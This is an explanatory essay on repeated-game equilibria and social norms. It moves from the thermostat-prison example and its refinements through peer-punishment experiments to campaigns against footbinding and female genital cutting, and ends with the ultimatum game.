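The comments on the follow-up post describe a weakness in the equilibrium. As long as everyone chooses 99, a player who would respond to a low setting by choosing 30 gets the same payoff as one who would respond by choosing 100. Selection therefore doesn't remove these forgiving players, and they could accumulate by chance. With two of them, the average in a punishment round is 98.6, which is cooler than the 99 of a normal round.

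Subgame perfection also doesn't explain how a hundred people would come to share such a rule. Another commenter suggests that the setting of 99 might date from a time when the prison was freezing and extra heat helped everyone, and that the taboo may have outlasted its purpose. Wolitzky reports that the general difficulty is called the "missing choreographer" problem, since equilibrium theory describes coordinated behavior without explaining how the players learned it.

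### Does costly punishment only add bad equilibria?

Taylor's post is a dialogue that uses the thermostats to argue against punishment. One character wants to punish people who made a catastrophe more likely. The other objects that this is utility pessimisation, which means choosing actions because they lower someone else's payoff, and that tit-for-tat is different because it only withholds help. They then consider adding a costly punishment to the prisoner's dilemma and conclude that this option allows more bad equilibria but no more good ones.

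Players with unlimited patience can sustain mutual cooperation without any extra punishment. Cooperation already gives each player more than its minmax payoff, so the folk theorem applies. A harsher punishment lowers the minmax payoff and makes possible equilibria that are worse than mutual defection.

This conclusion fails when players discount the future, as real players do. In the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, for example, both players might cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. Under Wolitzky's general condition, such a plan is stable only if the one-time gain from breaking it is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later round, where δ is the discount factor. Defecting gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3), so δ must be at least 1/2.

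Both players now have a third action. If both use it, each gets −1, and a player who does anything else against it gets less. A player who uses it against a cooperator gets at most 5. Both players using it is therefore an equilibrium of the single round, so a threat to use it forever is credible. A defector still gains 2 once but now loses 4 in each later round, so the required discount factor falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Players whose discount factor lies between these values can sustain mutual cooperation only with the harsher punishment.

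So costly punishment can add a good equilibrium, but it also adds bad ones. Average payoffs between −1 and 1, previously impossible in equilibrium, become possible. Mistakes also do more harm, because one accidental defection leaves both players at −1 forever instead of 1. A shorter punishment reduces that harm but is a weaker deterrent.

The thermostat game is a poor test of the general claim because players there don't need the threat of punishment to behave well. Choosing 30 is already best for each player in every round, so the ability to heat the room can only do harm. If the dials stopped at 40, the minmax level would be 39.9 and no equilibrium could be hotter than that. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are tempted to defect, and punishment is one of the few things that can overcome that temptation. Several commenters on the follow-up post similarly complained that the prisoners punish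 people for helping, whereas the dispute in the dialogue was about punishing people who do harm. The folk theorem covers both cases but doesn't establish which is more likely.

### Leaving together

Two prisoners can gain by leaving the equilibrium together. If both keep their dials at 30 and the other 98 punish them by setting theirs to 100, the average is (98 × 100 + 2 × 30)/100 = 98.6. This is cooler than the equilibrium temperature of 99, so the two are better off even while being punished. In the first round, before the others react, the average is 97.62.

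Each player who holds at 30 takes 0.7 degrees off a fully punished average. To beat an equilibrium at temperature T, a group therefore needs more than (100 − T)/0.7 members:

| Temperature in the equilibrium | Players needed to beat it |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2 |
| 98 | 3 |
| 90 | 15 |
| 65 | 51 |
| 50 | 72 |
| 31 | 99 |

The hottest equilibria are the easiest to leave, because the other players can hardly make things worse. An equilibrium at 65 is far less unpleasant, but escaping it takes a majority.

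Game theorists have refinements of Nash equilibrium that account for groups changing strategy together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of any size can change strategies together in a way that benefits all its members. This is a demanding standard because it counts even joint changes that would collapse when some members betrayed the rest. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only joint changes that are stable against further changes by members of the group.

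The equilibrium at 99 fails even the weaker test. As long as one of the two players stays at 30, the others will keep choosing 100 whatever the second one does, so the second does best by staying at 30 too, and neither has a reason to betray the other. Everyone choosing 30 in every round passes both tests, because no group can improve on the best possible temperature.

Both tests assume that the players can find each other and agree on a plan. If one player turns down the dial and waits for a partner, but no one joins, the temperature ends up at 99.3.

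### One player who never gives in

The players may not need an agreement to lower the temperature. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, another response to Taylor, describes a single player who chooses 30 and ignores the consequences. The rule then requires 100 in every round. Since no heavier penalty exists, each of the other players can lower its dial without being punished further, and the temperature can fall to 30.

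This works only if the others believe that the hold-out will persist. Taylor's equilibrium assumes that anyone who breaks the rule goes straight back to obeying it, and she acknowledges in her dialogue that this is an odd thing to expect of someone who has just broken it. Suppose a very patient player is deciding what to do in a punishment round. Lowering its dial makes the current round 0.7 degrees cooler. If someone else also breaks the rule in this round, the next round will be at 100 anyway, so lowering the dial does not make it any hotter. If nobody else does, lowering the dial makes the next round 1 degree hotter. The player should therefore lower its dial if it thinks the chance that someone else will break the rule is above about 30 per cent.

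With a hundred players, this means that each one can make mistakes only rarely. If everyone accidentally sets the dial too low about once in 280 rounds, each player faces a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the other 99 will do so in any given round. If mistakes are more frequent than that, obeying the rule is no longer in a player's interest.

Wolitzky describes a more general result about collective punishments, in which everyone's future gets better or worse together. In large groups where individual actions are noisy, such punishments can deter a temptation of fixed size only if players become more patient as the group grows, with the discount factor approaching 1 almost exponentially fast. All punishment in the thermostat game is collective, but the temptation shrinks as the group grows, because each of a thousand prisoners controls only a thousandth of the average. The result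 therefore does not rule out hot equilibria in very large prisons.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* also shows how to protect a bad equilibrium from hold-outs by starting at a lower temperature, which leaves room to raise it as punishment. If the equilibrium must withstand m hold-outs, the normal setting is 99 − m. After a round in which d players disobeyed, the required setting is 99 − m + d, up to a maximum of 100.

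With m = 10, the normal setting is 89. Suppose ten players keep their dials at 30 permanently, which raises the setting required of the others to 99. An eleventh player who joins them for one round lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees, but the other dials then go up to 100 in the next round, which raises it by about 0.9, so patient players will not join. If eleven players hold out permanently, the other dials are already at 100 and further hold-outs can't be punished. Until others follow them, though, the eleven face 92.3 degrees instead of 89.

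The method stops working at about m = 30. With 30 players holding out, only 70 are left to raise their dials, so an extra degree on each adds 0.7 degrees to the average. This is no more than a player saves by turning their dial down from 100 to 30, so larger steps would be needed to deter anyone. The graduated rule prevents one stubborn individual from freeing everyone else, but it gives no extra protection against a group that acts together. Sixteen players can beat an equilibrium at 89 under either rule.

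One commenter on the follow-up post ran a learning simulation with four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random setting, and Taylor's rule. At each step, an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked a new one, favoring strategies that had earned more. All ten runs ended with everyone at 30 within 10,000 steps. This suggests that a population is unlikely to reach the bad equilibrium by chance. But the agents started with random strategies rather than all following the shared rule, so the simulation doesn't show how long a population that began in the bad equilibrium would stay there, which another commenter asked about.

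### What if the players can reconsider?

Suppose the prisoners can talk after every round. Someone has just broken the rule, and the prisoners are about to set their dials to 100 as punishment. All of them, including the punishers, would rather ignore the violation and continue at 99. If they can agree to do so, the punishment never happens, and nothing stops the next player from choosing 30.

An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its possible continuations is better for everyone than another. In most games, such an equilibrium can still include punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector can make amends by cooperating for one round while the other player defects. With the standard payoffs, the original defector gets 0 in that round and the injured player gets 5, so the injured player has no reason to skip it. One such round is enough to sustain cooperation if the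 discount factor is at least two thirds.

The thermostat game has no such punishments, because nobody can benefit from the heat. The players have identical payoffs, so any two continuations are either equally good or one is better for everyone. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium therefore cannot include punishments, and without them every player chooses 30, so this refinement removes every bad equilibrium.

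The weak test for renegotiation-proofness would not rule out the bad equilibrium in every game with common interests. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that repeating any equilibrium of the single round is weakly renegotiation-proof, since every continuation is then the same. For example, a group that has settled on the worse of two technical standards passes the weak test if nobody can gain by switching alone. The strong test can reject such an equilibrium because it also compares it with others that the players might adopt. This problem does not arise in the thermostat game because its single round has only one equilibrium.

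The whole approach is weak because it assumes that the prisoners negotiate successfully. If they could agree after every round to skip a punishment, they could presumably have agreed to choose 30 in the first place.

### Small doubts about the other players

In the chain-store game, slight uncertainty about the incumbent let it keep entrants out. In games of common interest, where one outcome is best for everyone, uncertainty can instead push players towards that outcome. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, studied two players who repeat such a game many times. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other follows a fixed strategy that depends only on a limited number of recent rounds. The repeated game then has an equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation), and every such equilibrium gives both players close to their best possible payoffs.

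With two players, one only needs to convince the other that it will cooperate from now on. This does not settle the case of a hundred thermostats, because a player who has convinced one other prisoner must still convince 98 more. *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) extends the idea to any finite number of players, under different assumptions. Players do not discount the future, a computer program must be able to carry out their strategies, and there is a small chance that any player is using some other program from a sufficiently wide range.

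In the proof, the players reveal their intentions in turn. The first player works through a list of uncooperative programs, and in each round does something that the next program on the list would not have done. After enough rounds, the others have ruled out so many of these programs that this player is, as far as they can tell, by far most likely to cooperate. The second player then does the same, and so on. The last player, now almost sure that all the others will cooperate, does best to cooperate too. The second-to-last player can foresee this, so it has reason to send its own signal, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier player, back to the first.

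The thermostat game fits their definition of common interest, so under these assumptions its only equilibrium outcome is 30. But the signalling could take a very long time. This delay doesn't matter to players who do not discount the future, but with a discount factor of 0.7, the first ten rounds account for almost all of the weight in a player's total payoff. The proof also needs a last player, and Anderlini and Sabourian show that the result fails when there are infinitely many players.

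### Turning the dials one at a time

In Taylor's example, all the prisoners set their dials at the same moment. Letting only one prisoner change the dial setting at a time is the simplest change to the example and the most damaging to it. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) showed that when players have identical interests and only one can change its action at a time, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives sufficiently patient players almost the best possible payoff. The result holds for any finite number of players, whether they move in a fixed order or at random times.

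In the thermostat game, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose all the dials are at 30, and consider the worst equilibrium that could follow. The player whose turn it is can leave its dial alone. It then enjoys the best temperature for one more period, after which all the dials are still at 30. The worst equilibrium value must therefore be at least a weighted average of the best payoff and itself, which is possible only if it equals the best payoff. Once the room is cool, it stays cool.
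2. Suppose 99 dials are at 30 and the last player has its turn. It can bring about the best outcome immediately and permanently, so it does.
3. Suppose 98 dials are at 30. The next player knows that if it lowers its dial, the last player will follow, so it lowers its dial. The same reasoning works for 97, and so on back to a room in which every dial is at 99.

Threats fail when the prisoners take turns, because retaliating by turning up a dial harms the retaliator exactly as much as the target. When everyone moves at once, each prisoner chooses 100 because they expect all the others to do the same. When they take turns, each prisoner can see that a dial someone else has turned down will stay down for a while, and can turn down their own too. They don't need to be patient, since turning down a dial helps immediately as well as later. The prisoners would lower their dials one after another,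 and after a hundred turns the room would be at 30.

Yoon describes the same effect in terms of minmax payoffs. When the players in his two-player example alternate, the effective minmax rises from 2 to 3, the best payoff in the game. He finds that the effective minmax also rises to the best payoff in any game of identical interests, with any number of players, where only one player can move in each period. The hottest equilibrium temperature for the thermostats therefore falls from just under 99.3 to 30.

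None of this applies to the game as Taylor describes it, in which everyone moves simultaneously, so the equilibrium at 99 stands. But people can turn real dials at any time, and getting a hundred of them to do it at the same instant would take some effort. This makes the thermostat example much more fragile than it seems from the arithmetic alone.

The escape depends on the players having the same interests. Lagunoff and Matsui note that if the payoffs of two players can vary independently, the folk theorem holds again for very patient players, even when they take turns. Takahashi (2005), in *Infinite horizon common interest games with perfect information*, uses a number K to measure how much disagreement is tolerable. K is the most harm a player can do to others for each unit of harm to itself, and in the thermostat game it is 1. Takahashi's condition for every subgame-perfect outcome to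 be efficient is that the payoffs still at stake shrink each period to less than 1/K of their previous size. If players take turns and discount at a constant rate, this means a discount factor below 1/K. When a punisher can do 1.25 units of harm to others for each unit of harm to itself, the condition requires a discount factor below 0.8, so here the more patient players risk getting stuck in an inefficient equilibrium.

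Payments between the players can make up for differences in their interests. Dutta and Siconolfi (2017) show that if players take turns and can commit to payments one period ahead, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the sum of their payoffs. But other equilibria are possible if players' strategies depend on an unlimited memory of past payments.

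## Peer punishment that keeps harmful norms in place

In the thermostat prison, nobody can punish one prisoner without heating everyone. Members of a real group can usually fine, insult, beat or shun only the offender, so a lone dissenter has far more to fear. But punishing takes effort and can be dangerous, so a member who gains nothing from a rule has little obvious reason to enforce it.

### Punishing people who do not punish

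The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1986) studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, using simulated groups of 20 players. When a player cheated, the cheat gained 3 points and each of the others lost 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Players differed in how readily they cheated and how often they punished, and those with higher scores left more copies of themselves. Punishment tended to die out because players who left it to others avoided losing 2 points each time, and cheating then spread.

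Axelrod next let players punish anyone who had seen cheating and not punished it. He called this a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. In all five of his runs, players kept punishing, and cheating became rare. One of his historical examples shows that a metanorm can also protect lynching. In 1930 a mob in Texas burned down a courthouse to kill a black prisoner inside. When a bystander remarked that the fire was a shame, someone hit him in the mouth with a bottle and broke several of his teeth.

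Later researchers disagree about how much to trust Axelrod's simulations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, rebuilt the model and got the opposite results when they ran it for longer or slightly changed its parameters. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supports Axelrod, but not his suggestion that a player's willingness to punish cheats must be linked to its willingness to punish those who let cheats off. Metanorms can evidently protect a norm for a long time, but Axelrod's five runs of a hundred generations are not enough to show that they protect it permanently.

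In a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave a more general argument about "moralistic" strategies, which punish people who break a rule, people who fail to punish rule-breakers, and people who fail to punish those who failed to punish. If such a strategy is common and the punishment is heavy enough, no rare alternative can displace it. This holds whatever the rule requires, so it applies equally to sharing food and to a custom that injures everyone who follows it. The folk theorem also allows a wide range of behavior to be stable, but Boyd and Richerson's result needs only penalties aimed at individuals.

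### What enforcement costs when almost everyone complies

Suppose a hundred families follow a custom that lowers each family's payoff by 10 a year and benefits nobody. Punishing an offender lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the offender's by 3. Every family is supposed to punish any family that drops the custom or fails to punish.

- A family that drops the custom alone saves 10 and loses 3 to each of the other 99, or 297 in total.
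- A family that keeps the custom but refuses to punish the dissenter saves 1. The others then punish it too, and it loses almost 300.
- While every family complies, there is nobody to punish, so the threat costs nothing to maintain. If each family slips by accident once in a hundred years, there is about one offender a year, and each family spends about 1 on punishment. If a tenth of the families broke the rule, each would spend about 10.

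Following the custom lowers a person's payoff by 10 whatever the others do, while enforcing it lowers the payoff very little once compliance is high. This difference is central to *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), which examines how punishment that harms the punisher could have evolved in large groups. People who comply but never punish still do slightly better than punishers, so punishers need some offsetting advantage.

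In Boyd and colleagues' model, competition between groups sustains punishment, because more cooperative groups replace less cooperative ones. This competition should work against harmful customs, although perhaps slowly. Henrich and Boyd (2001) address the same problem, that cooperators who don't punish can exploit the benefit punishers provide, but they rely on a slight tendency to copy the majority. This tendency would protect a harmful custom just as well as a useful one.

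The hundred families can also leave together, but this may take far more of them than the two prisoners who could defeat the equilibrium at 99 degrees. If every remaining family can punish every dissenter, 97 families must leave at once to be better off. If each remaining family can punish only one dissenter a year, 24 are enough, because the other 76 can then inflict a total loss of 228, or 9.5 per dissenter, which is less than the 10 that each dissenter saves. The number needed therefore depends heavily on how much punishment the enforcers can inflict, and a campaign can reduce it by protecting dissenters as well as by recruiting them.

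### Punishing free riders, and punishing the generous

Most experiments on peer punishment use a rule that helps the group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four people each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid every member 0.4 tokens. Contributing a token therefore lost the contributor 0.6 but gained the group 0.6 overall, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In half of the rounds, players could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing what everyone had contributed.

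When the same four people stayed together for ten rounds, they contributed an average of 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the last round, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53 per cent contributed nothing when it wasn't. Punishment also raised the average from 3.7 to 11.5 when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. The players knew which round was the last, so by backward induction a selfish player would never punish. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders, which makes the threat credible even when the punisher has no plan to profit from it.

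Anger can have other targets. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. In every city some people punished members who had contributed as much as they had or more, but they did so much more often in some cities than in others. These are the average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities:

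| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. Cities with more punishment of generous members had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found the same harm in southern Europe, but not in a game where the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received. In that game, punishment raised contributions substantially.

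Revenge probably explains much of this. Players did not know who had punished them but could guess that high contributors had. Those who lost more to punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of high contributors in countries where the rule of law was weak and people tolerated tax evasion and fare dodging.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, which experimentally varied how common cooperation was, warns that comparisons of punishment and cooperation between societies show only correlations, so low cooperation may be a result of antisocial punishment rather than its cause. But antisocial punishment cannot fully explain the low cooperation in the 16 cities, because where people later punished the generous most, they already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been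 punished.

Revenge can keep a group poor even if its members share no rule against generosity, so these results do not yet show a group enforcing a harmful norm.

### A common pool that destroys money

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested this by lowering the return on contributions. In the harshest version, each unit contributed to the pool paid only 0.2 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2 overall. In a milder version, each unit paid 0.25 to each member, so contributions redistributed money without changing the total. In the experiment, 232 students in Melbourne played 20 rounds in fixed groups. As in the 16-city study, a penalty point cost the punisher 1 and the target 3.

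| Return to each member | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (group breaks even) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 (group loses) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Most of the punishment fell on low contributors. Across both versions, people who contributed less than the others' average received 1.20 penalty points per round, and those who contributed more received 0.35. The difference amounts to 2.55 units of lost earnings, enough to make it worth contributing about three extra units, and contributions rose by roughly that much.

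In the version where the group lost, members of groups with punishment contributed 2.7 units more per round than members of groups without it. A fifth of these extra contributions disappeared, which lowered each member's earnings by 10.8 units over the 20 rounds. The average member lost about another 39 units to punishment, because the groups handed out an average of 39 penalty points each in the first 19 rounds and every point destroyed 4 units. However, half of the groups handed out 12 points or fewer, and every player had received 600 units to start with, so most groups did themselves only modest harm.

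Abbink and colleagues tested whether a shared norm lay behind the punishment by showing 115 other people the instructions and asking how appropriate each contribution was. They paid these participants for matching the most common answer, to encourage them to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated a contribution of zero as very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that wasted nothing. People who saw a record of earlier rounds that contained more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly.

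The experiment's evidence against simple retaliation is weaker than Abbink and colleagues suggest. They hid the punishers' identities, but people in the 16-city study took revenge despite the same precaution. Still, vengeful players would mostly have punished high contributors, and low contributors received most of the punishment in this experiment. Abbink and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish a social norm from a personal moral belief in generosity, which some people would hold regardless of what others thought.

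The result also covers a narrower range of rules than Boyd and Richerson's "anything else". Contributing to a pool looks generous, and a person who keeps everything while others contribute looks unfair, even when the pool destroys money. People may not enforce a rule that doesn't resemble fairness in this way. In the experiment that varied how common cooperation was, people punished defection itself, not departures from what the majority did. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* points out that earlier evidence that people punish nonconformity has another explanation, since punishing defectors is less of a burden when there are few of them. Both results suggest that people are more willing to enforce a harmful custom if it looks like a duty to others. Pressure to conform may be stronger in large groups than in the two-person game of the first experiment, a possibility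 acknowledged in its discussion.

Rewards can also support such customs. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that people made more inefficient contributions when they could reward each other. Someone who stops giving expensive wedding presents, for example, may lose goodwill even if nobody punishes them.

It is less clear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment in which strangers were no more likely to punish serious violations than minor ones, and feared retaliation more when the violation was more serious. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes considerable disagreement about whether people outside economic games, and outside the rich Western societies that supply most participants,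 punish at all when doing so leaves them worse off. A village where everyone knows everyone differs from both settings, because people can punish through gossip and exclusion, which harm the punisher much less than confronting a stranger does.

### Enforcing a rule that one privately rejects

People may enforce a rule they dislike to hide that they dislike it. In two studies reported in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), the sociologists Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy pressured participants to go along with other people's opinions, first of some wines and then of an academic text. One member of the group then openly disagreed. Participants who had gone along with the group for appearances publicly criticised the dissenter. In a third study, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic really believed in the norm.

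A custom can therefore survive with few sincere supporters. Each person complies because the others seem to believe in it, and criticises dissenters to avoid looking insincere, which makes the others think support is wider than it is. But people give up almost nothing by criticising a stranger's taste in wine, so the experiments do not show how much they would sacrifice to keep up the pretence.

Accurate information about what people think should weaken a rule of this kind. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms* with young married men in Riyadh. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Telling them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23 to 32 per cent, and this did not require any of them to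 change his mind about the custom. Where most people sincerely support a custom, the same kind of information would strengthen it.

### How families stopped binding their daughters' feet

For centuries many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet to keep them small, causing lasting pain and disability. Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains the practice as a marriage convention. Parents bound their daughters' feet because other families wanted brides with bound feet. A family that stopped alone could spare its daughter the pain but might leave her without a husband, so parents who hated the practice continued it.

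From the late nineteenth century, reformers organised families into societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise solved the problem that had kept families from stopping alone, since it guaranteed that some young men would be looking for wives with natural feet. A society needed only enough families for their children to find matches among one another, even if most of the district stayed out, and every new member made joining safer for the next.

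In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to zero by 1919, according to figures Mackie cites. A custom that had lasted for about a thousand years vanished there in a generation, as one would expect if families were waiting for each other to stop.

The speed fits Mackie's explanation but does not prove it. Governments also campaigned against foot-binding in these years. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed elderly women across rural China for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), argue that binding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory-made goods took away the income from that work. If they are right, many families stopped because binding no longer brought in income, and they might have stopped without any pledge. Separating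 the two explanations would require comparing districts that had pledge societies with similar districts that did not.

### Why female genital cutting is a harder case

Mackie predicted that pledges could also end infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting. In 1997, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara publicly renounced cutting after taking a course run by the organisation Tostan. Public declarations by whole communities then became a standard part of campaigns against cutting in several countries.

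Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested the theory behind these campaigns in *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm*. If each family mainly wants to do what its neighbours do, cutting should become nearly universal in communities above a tipping point and nearly disappear in those below it. Intermediate rates should therefore be rare.

The researchers measured cutting in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They used the henna that families put on girls' feet at the time of cutting as a sign of recent cutting, so they did not have to rely only on parents' reports. Rates varied smoothly from low to high across communities, and families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who did not. A family in such a community can evidently stop without waiting for a large majority to join it.

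Defenders of the coordination account can reply that the community may be the wrong unit of analysis. If families coordinate within clans or marriage circles, a village with a rate of 50 per cent might contain some circles where everyone cuts and others where nobody does. Families may also differ in how strongly they favour cutting, in which case a stable mixture is possible even though neighbours influence one another. The Sudanese data are strong evidence against the simple model, in which every community has one tipping point and all families are alike, but they don't rule out social influence.

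The pressure may also come from other women. In Senegal and The Gambia, Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) found little support for the idea that cutting was mainly a condition of marriage. Women used it to decide whom to include and respect, and the older women in a husband's family could ridicule his young uncut wife. This is closer to peer punishment than to Mackie's marriage convention. A pledge to let sons marry uncut women would not protect her from ridicule unless her in-laws also changed their minds.

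### What campaigns can expect from a tipping point

A campaign that relies on a tipping point expects to persuade a minority of families to stop, and expects social influence to persuade the others. The result depends on how many more families follow each one that stops. Suppose that every ten families who stop lead four others to stop, that those four lead 1.6 more, and so on. Persuading ten families then leads only about 17 to stop in total. The process keeps going by itself only if every ten families lead at least ten more to stop. A campaign that wrongly assumes they will is going to leave too early.

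There is also no standard number of families that will tip a community. In the example of the hundred families, the number needed ranged from 24 to 97 depending only on how much the enforcers could punish. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) found that committed minorities of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention in online groups of 20 to 30 people, but those groups were only agreeing on a name for a face in a photograph. The members had no reason to prefer one name to another, and nobody punished those who switched.

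A campaign's results also depend on which families it approaches first. Efferson, Vogt and Ernst Fehr argued in a 2020 article that persuading the most willing families first can produce little further change, because the remaining families are the most attached to the practice and the least likely to follow an example. Recruiting more widely is harder at first but leaves some persuadable families to be influenced by those who have already stopped.

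Where influence between families is weak, campaigns have to change what individual families want. Vogt, Efferson and colleagues (2016) tried this in Sudan with feature-length films in which members of an extended family argue about cutting. The films improved viewers' attitudes towards uncut girls, but parents whose attitudes improve may still have their own daughters cut.

Some families in Somalia have moved from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting instead of stopping altogether. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Selim Gulesci and colleagues, 2021) models such an intermediate practice as a possible route out of a harmful norm. A family that adopts the milder form risks less disapproval than one that stops, because it departs less from its neighbours' expectations. But if the milder form becomes acceptable enough, families may settle on it permanently, and peer pressure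 will then keep it in place as it did infibulation.

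## Refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game

People's willingness to punish others even when it hurts them too can keep a harmful custom going, but it can also protect them from a bad bargain. The simplest example is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. They play once and cannot negotiate. A responder who rejects an offer of $2 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8.

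The game simplifies many real negotiations. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares it to the sale of a used car that is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. Any price in between benefits both. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller a tenth of the $3,000 gain from the trade.

### Why a policy of refusal earns more

Once the proposer has made an offer, a responder who cares only about money does better to accept $1 than to get nothing. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the responder therefore accepts every positive offer, and a proposer who foresees this offers $1 or even nothing.

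*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that every possible split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. If the responder's policy is to reject anything below $5, the proposer does best to offer $5, and the same is true of $9. Subgame perfection excludes these equilibria because a selfish responder would not carry out the rejection.

A responder who can make the policy binding and known in advance gets $5 instead of $1. If some proposers still offer $1, the responder loses $1 by rejecting each of those offers but gains $4 from each proposer persuaded to offer $5. By the break-even formula, the policy pays if it persuades more than one proposer in five.

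Rejecting an unfair offer harms both players, so a policy of rejecting such offers is a threat in the same formal sense as a kidnapper's. It is not extortion, though, because it leaves the proposer no worse off than he would have been without a deal.

### What people do

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had people play for sums of up to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, the average offer in 21 games was 37 per cent of the sum, and seven proposers offered half; when the players returned a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

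Later experiments confirmed the pattern. In their review, Güth and Kocher report that average offers are usually between 40 and 50 per cent, and that responders almost always accept them. The acceptance rate drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent. A proposer therefore earns the most by offering half or about 40 per cent, so even a selfish proposer has reason to be fairly generous.

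People's idea of a fair offer depends on the circumstances. When experimenters auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders and typically offered about a third of the money. Groups also differ in how readily they refuse low offers. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent.

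One possible explanation for these refusals is that responders want money but sometimes make mistakes, which cost them little when the offer is small. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) compares several such models with the experimental evidence. Under these models, the most common minimum acceptable offer would be zero and higher minimums would be steadily rarer, but this pattern does not appear in laboratory experiments.

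Responders also consider what the proposer could have done. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which people were far more willing to accept $2 when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes cannot explain this. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* found no correlation between people's tendency to reject low offers and their prosocial behaviour in other games. Both findings fit the idea that refusal is a defence against being short-changed, although anger at a mean proposer would produce much the same results.

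### How refusal can evolve

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, describe how refusing an offer can benefit the person who refuses. In their simulations, pairs drawn from 100 players split a sum of 1, and each player proposes about 50 times and responds about 50 times per generation. Each player has a fixed offer and a fixed minimum they will accept. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit both numbers with small random changes. When players know nothing about each other's past, offers and minimums both fall almost to zero.

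The results change when a share of the population hears about each accepted offer. A proposer then makes his usual offer unless he knows that the responder has accepted less, in which case he offers the lower amount. Proposers also sometimes reduce their offers slightly to find people who will accept less. Accepting a low offer therefore leads to worse offers later, even from proposers the responder has never met. As the share of players who hear about each deal grows, both the offers and the minimums that responders accept approach one half.

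A version with only two possible offers, high and low, shows why information matters so much. When everybody offers the high amount, tolerant players, who would accept the low one, earn as much as players who would refuse it. Tolerant players can therefore become common by chance, like the forgiving prisoners in the thermostat game, and low offers then become profitable. If proposers have a little information about responders, they offer tolerant players slightly less, so tolerant players earn less than those who refuse low offers. Suppose the high offer is 0.4 and tolerant players get 0.1 less on average. Some players offer and demand the high amount, and the rest offer and accept the low one. The first group takes over if it starts with more than 30 per cent of the population.

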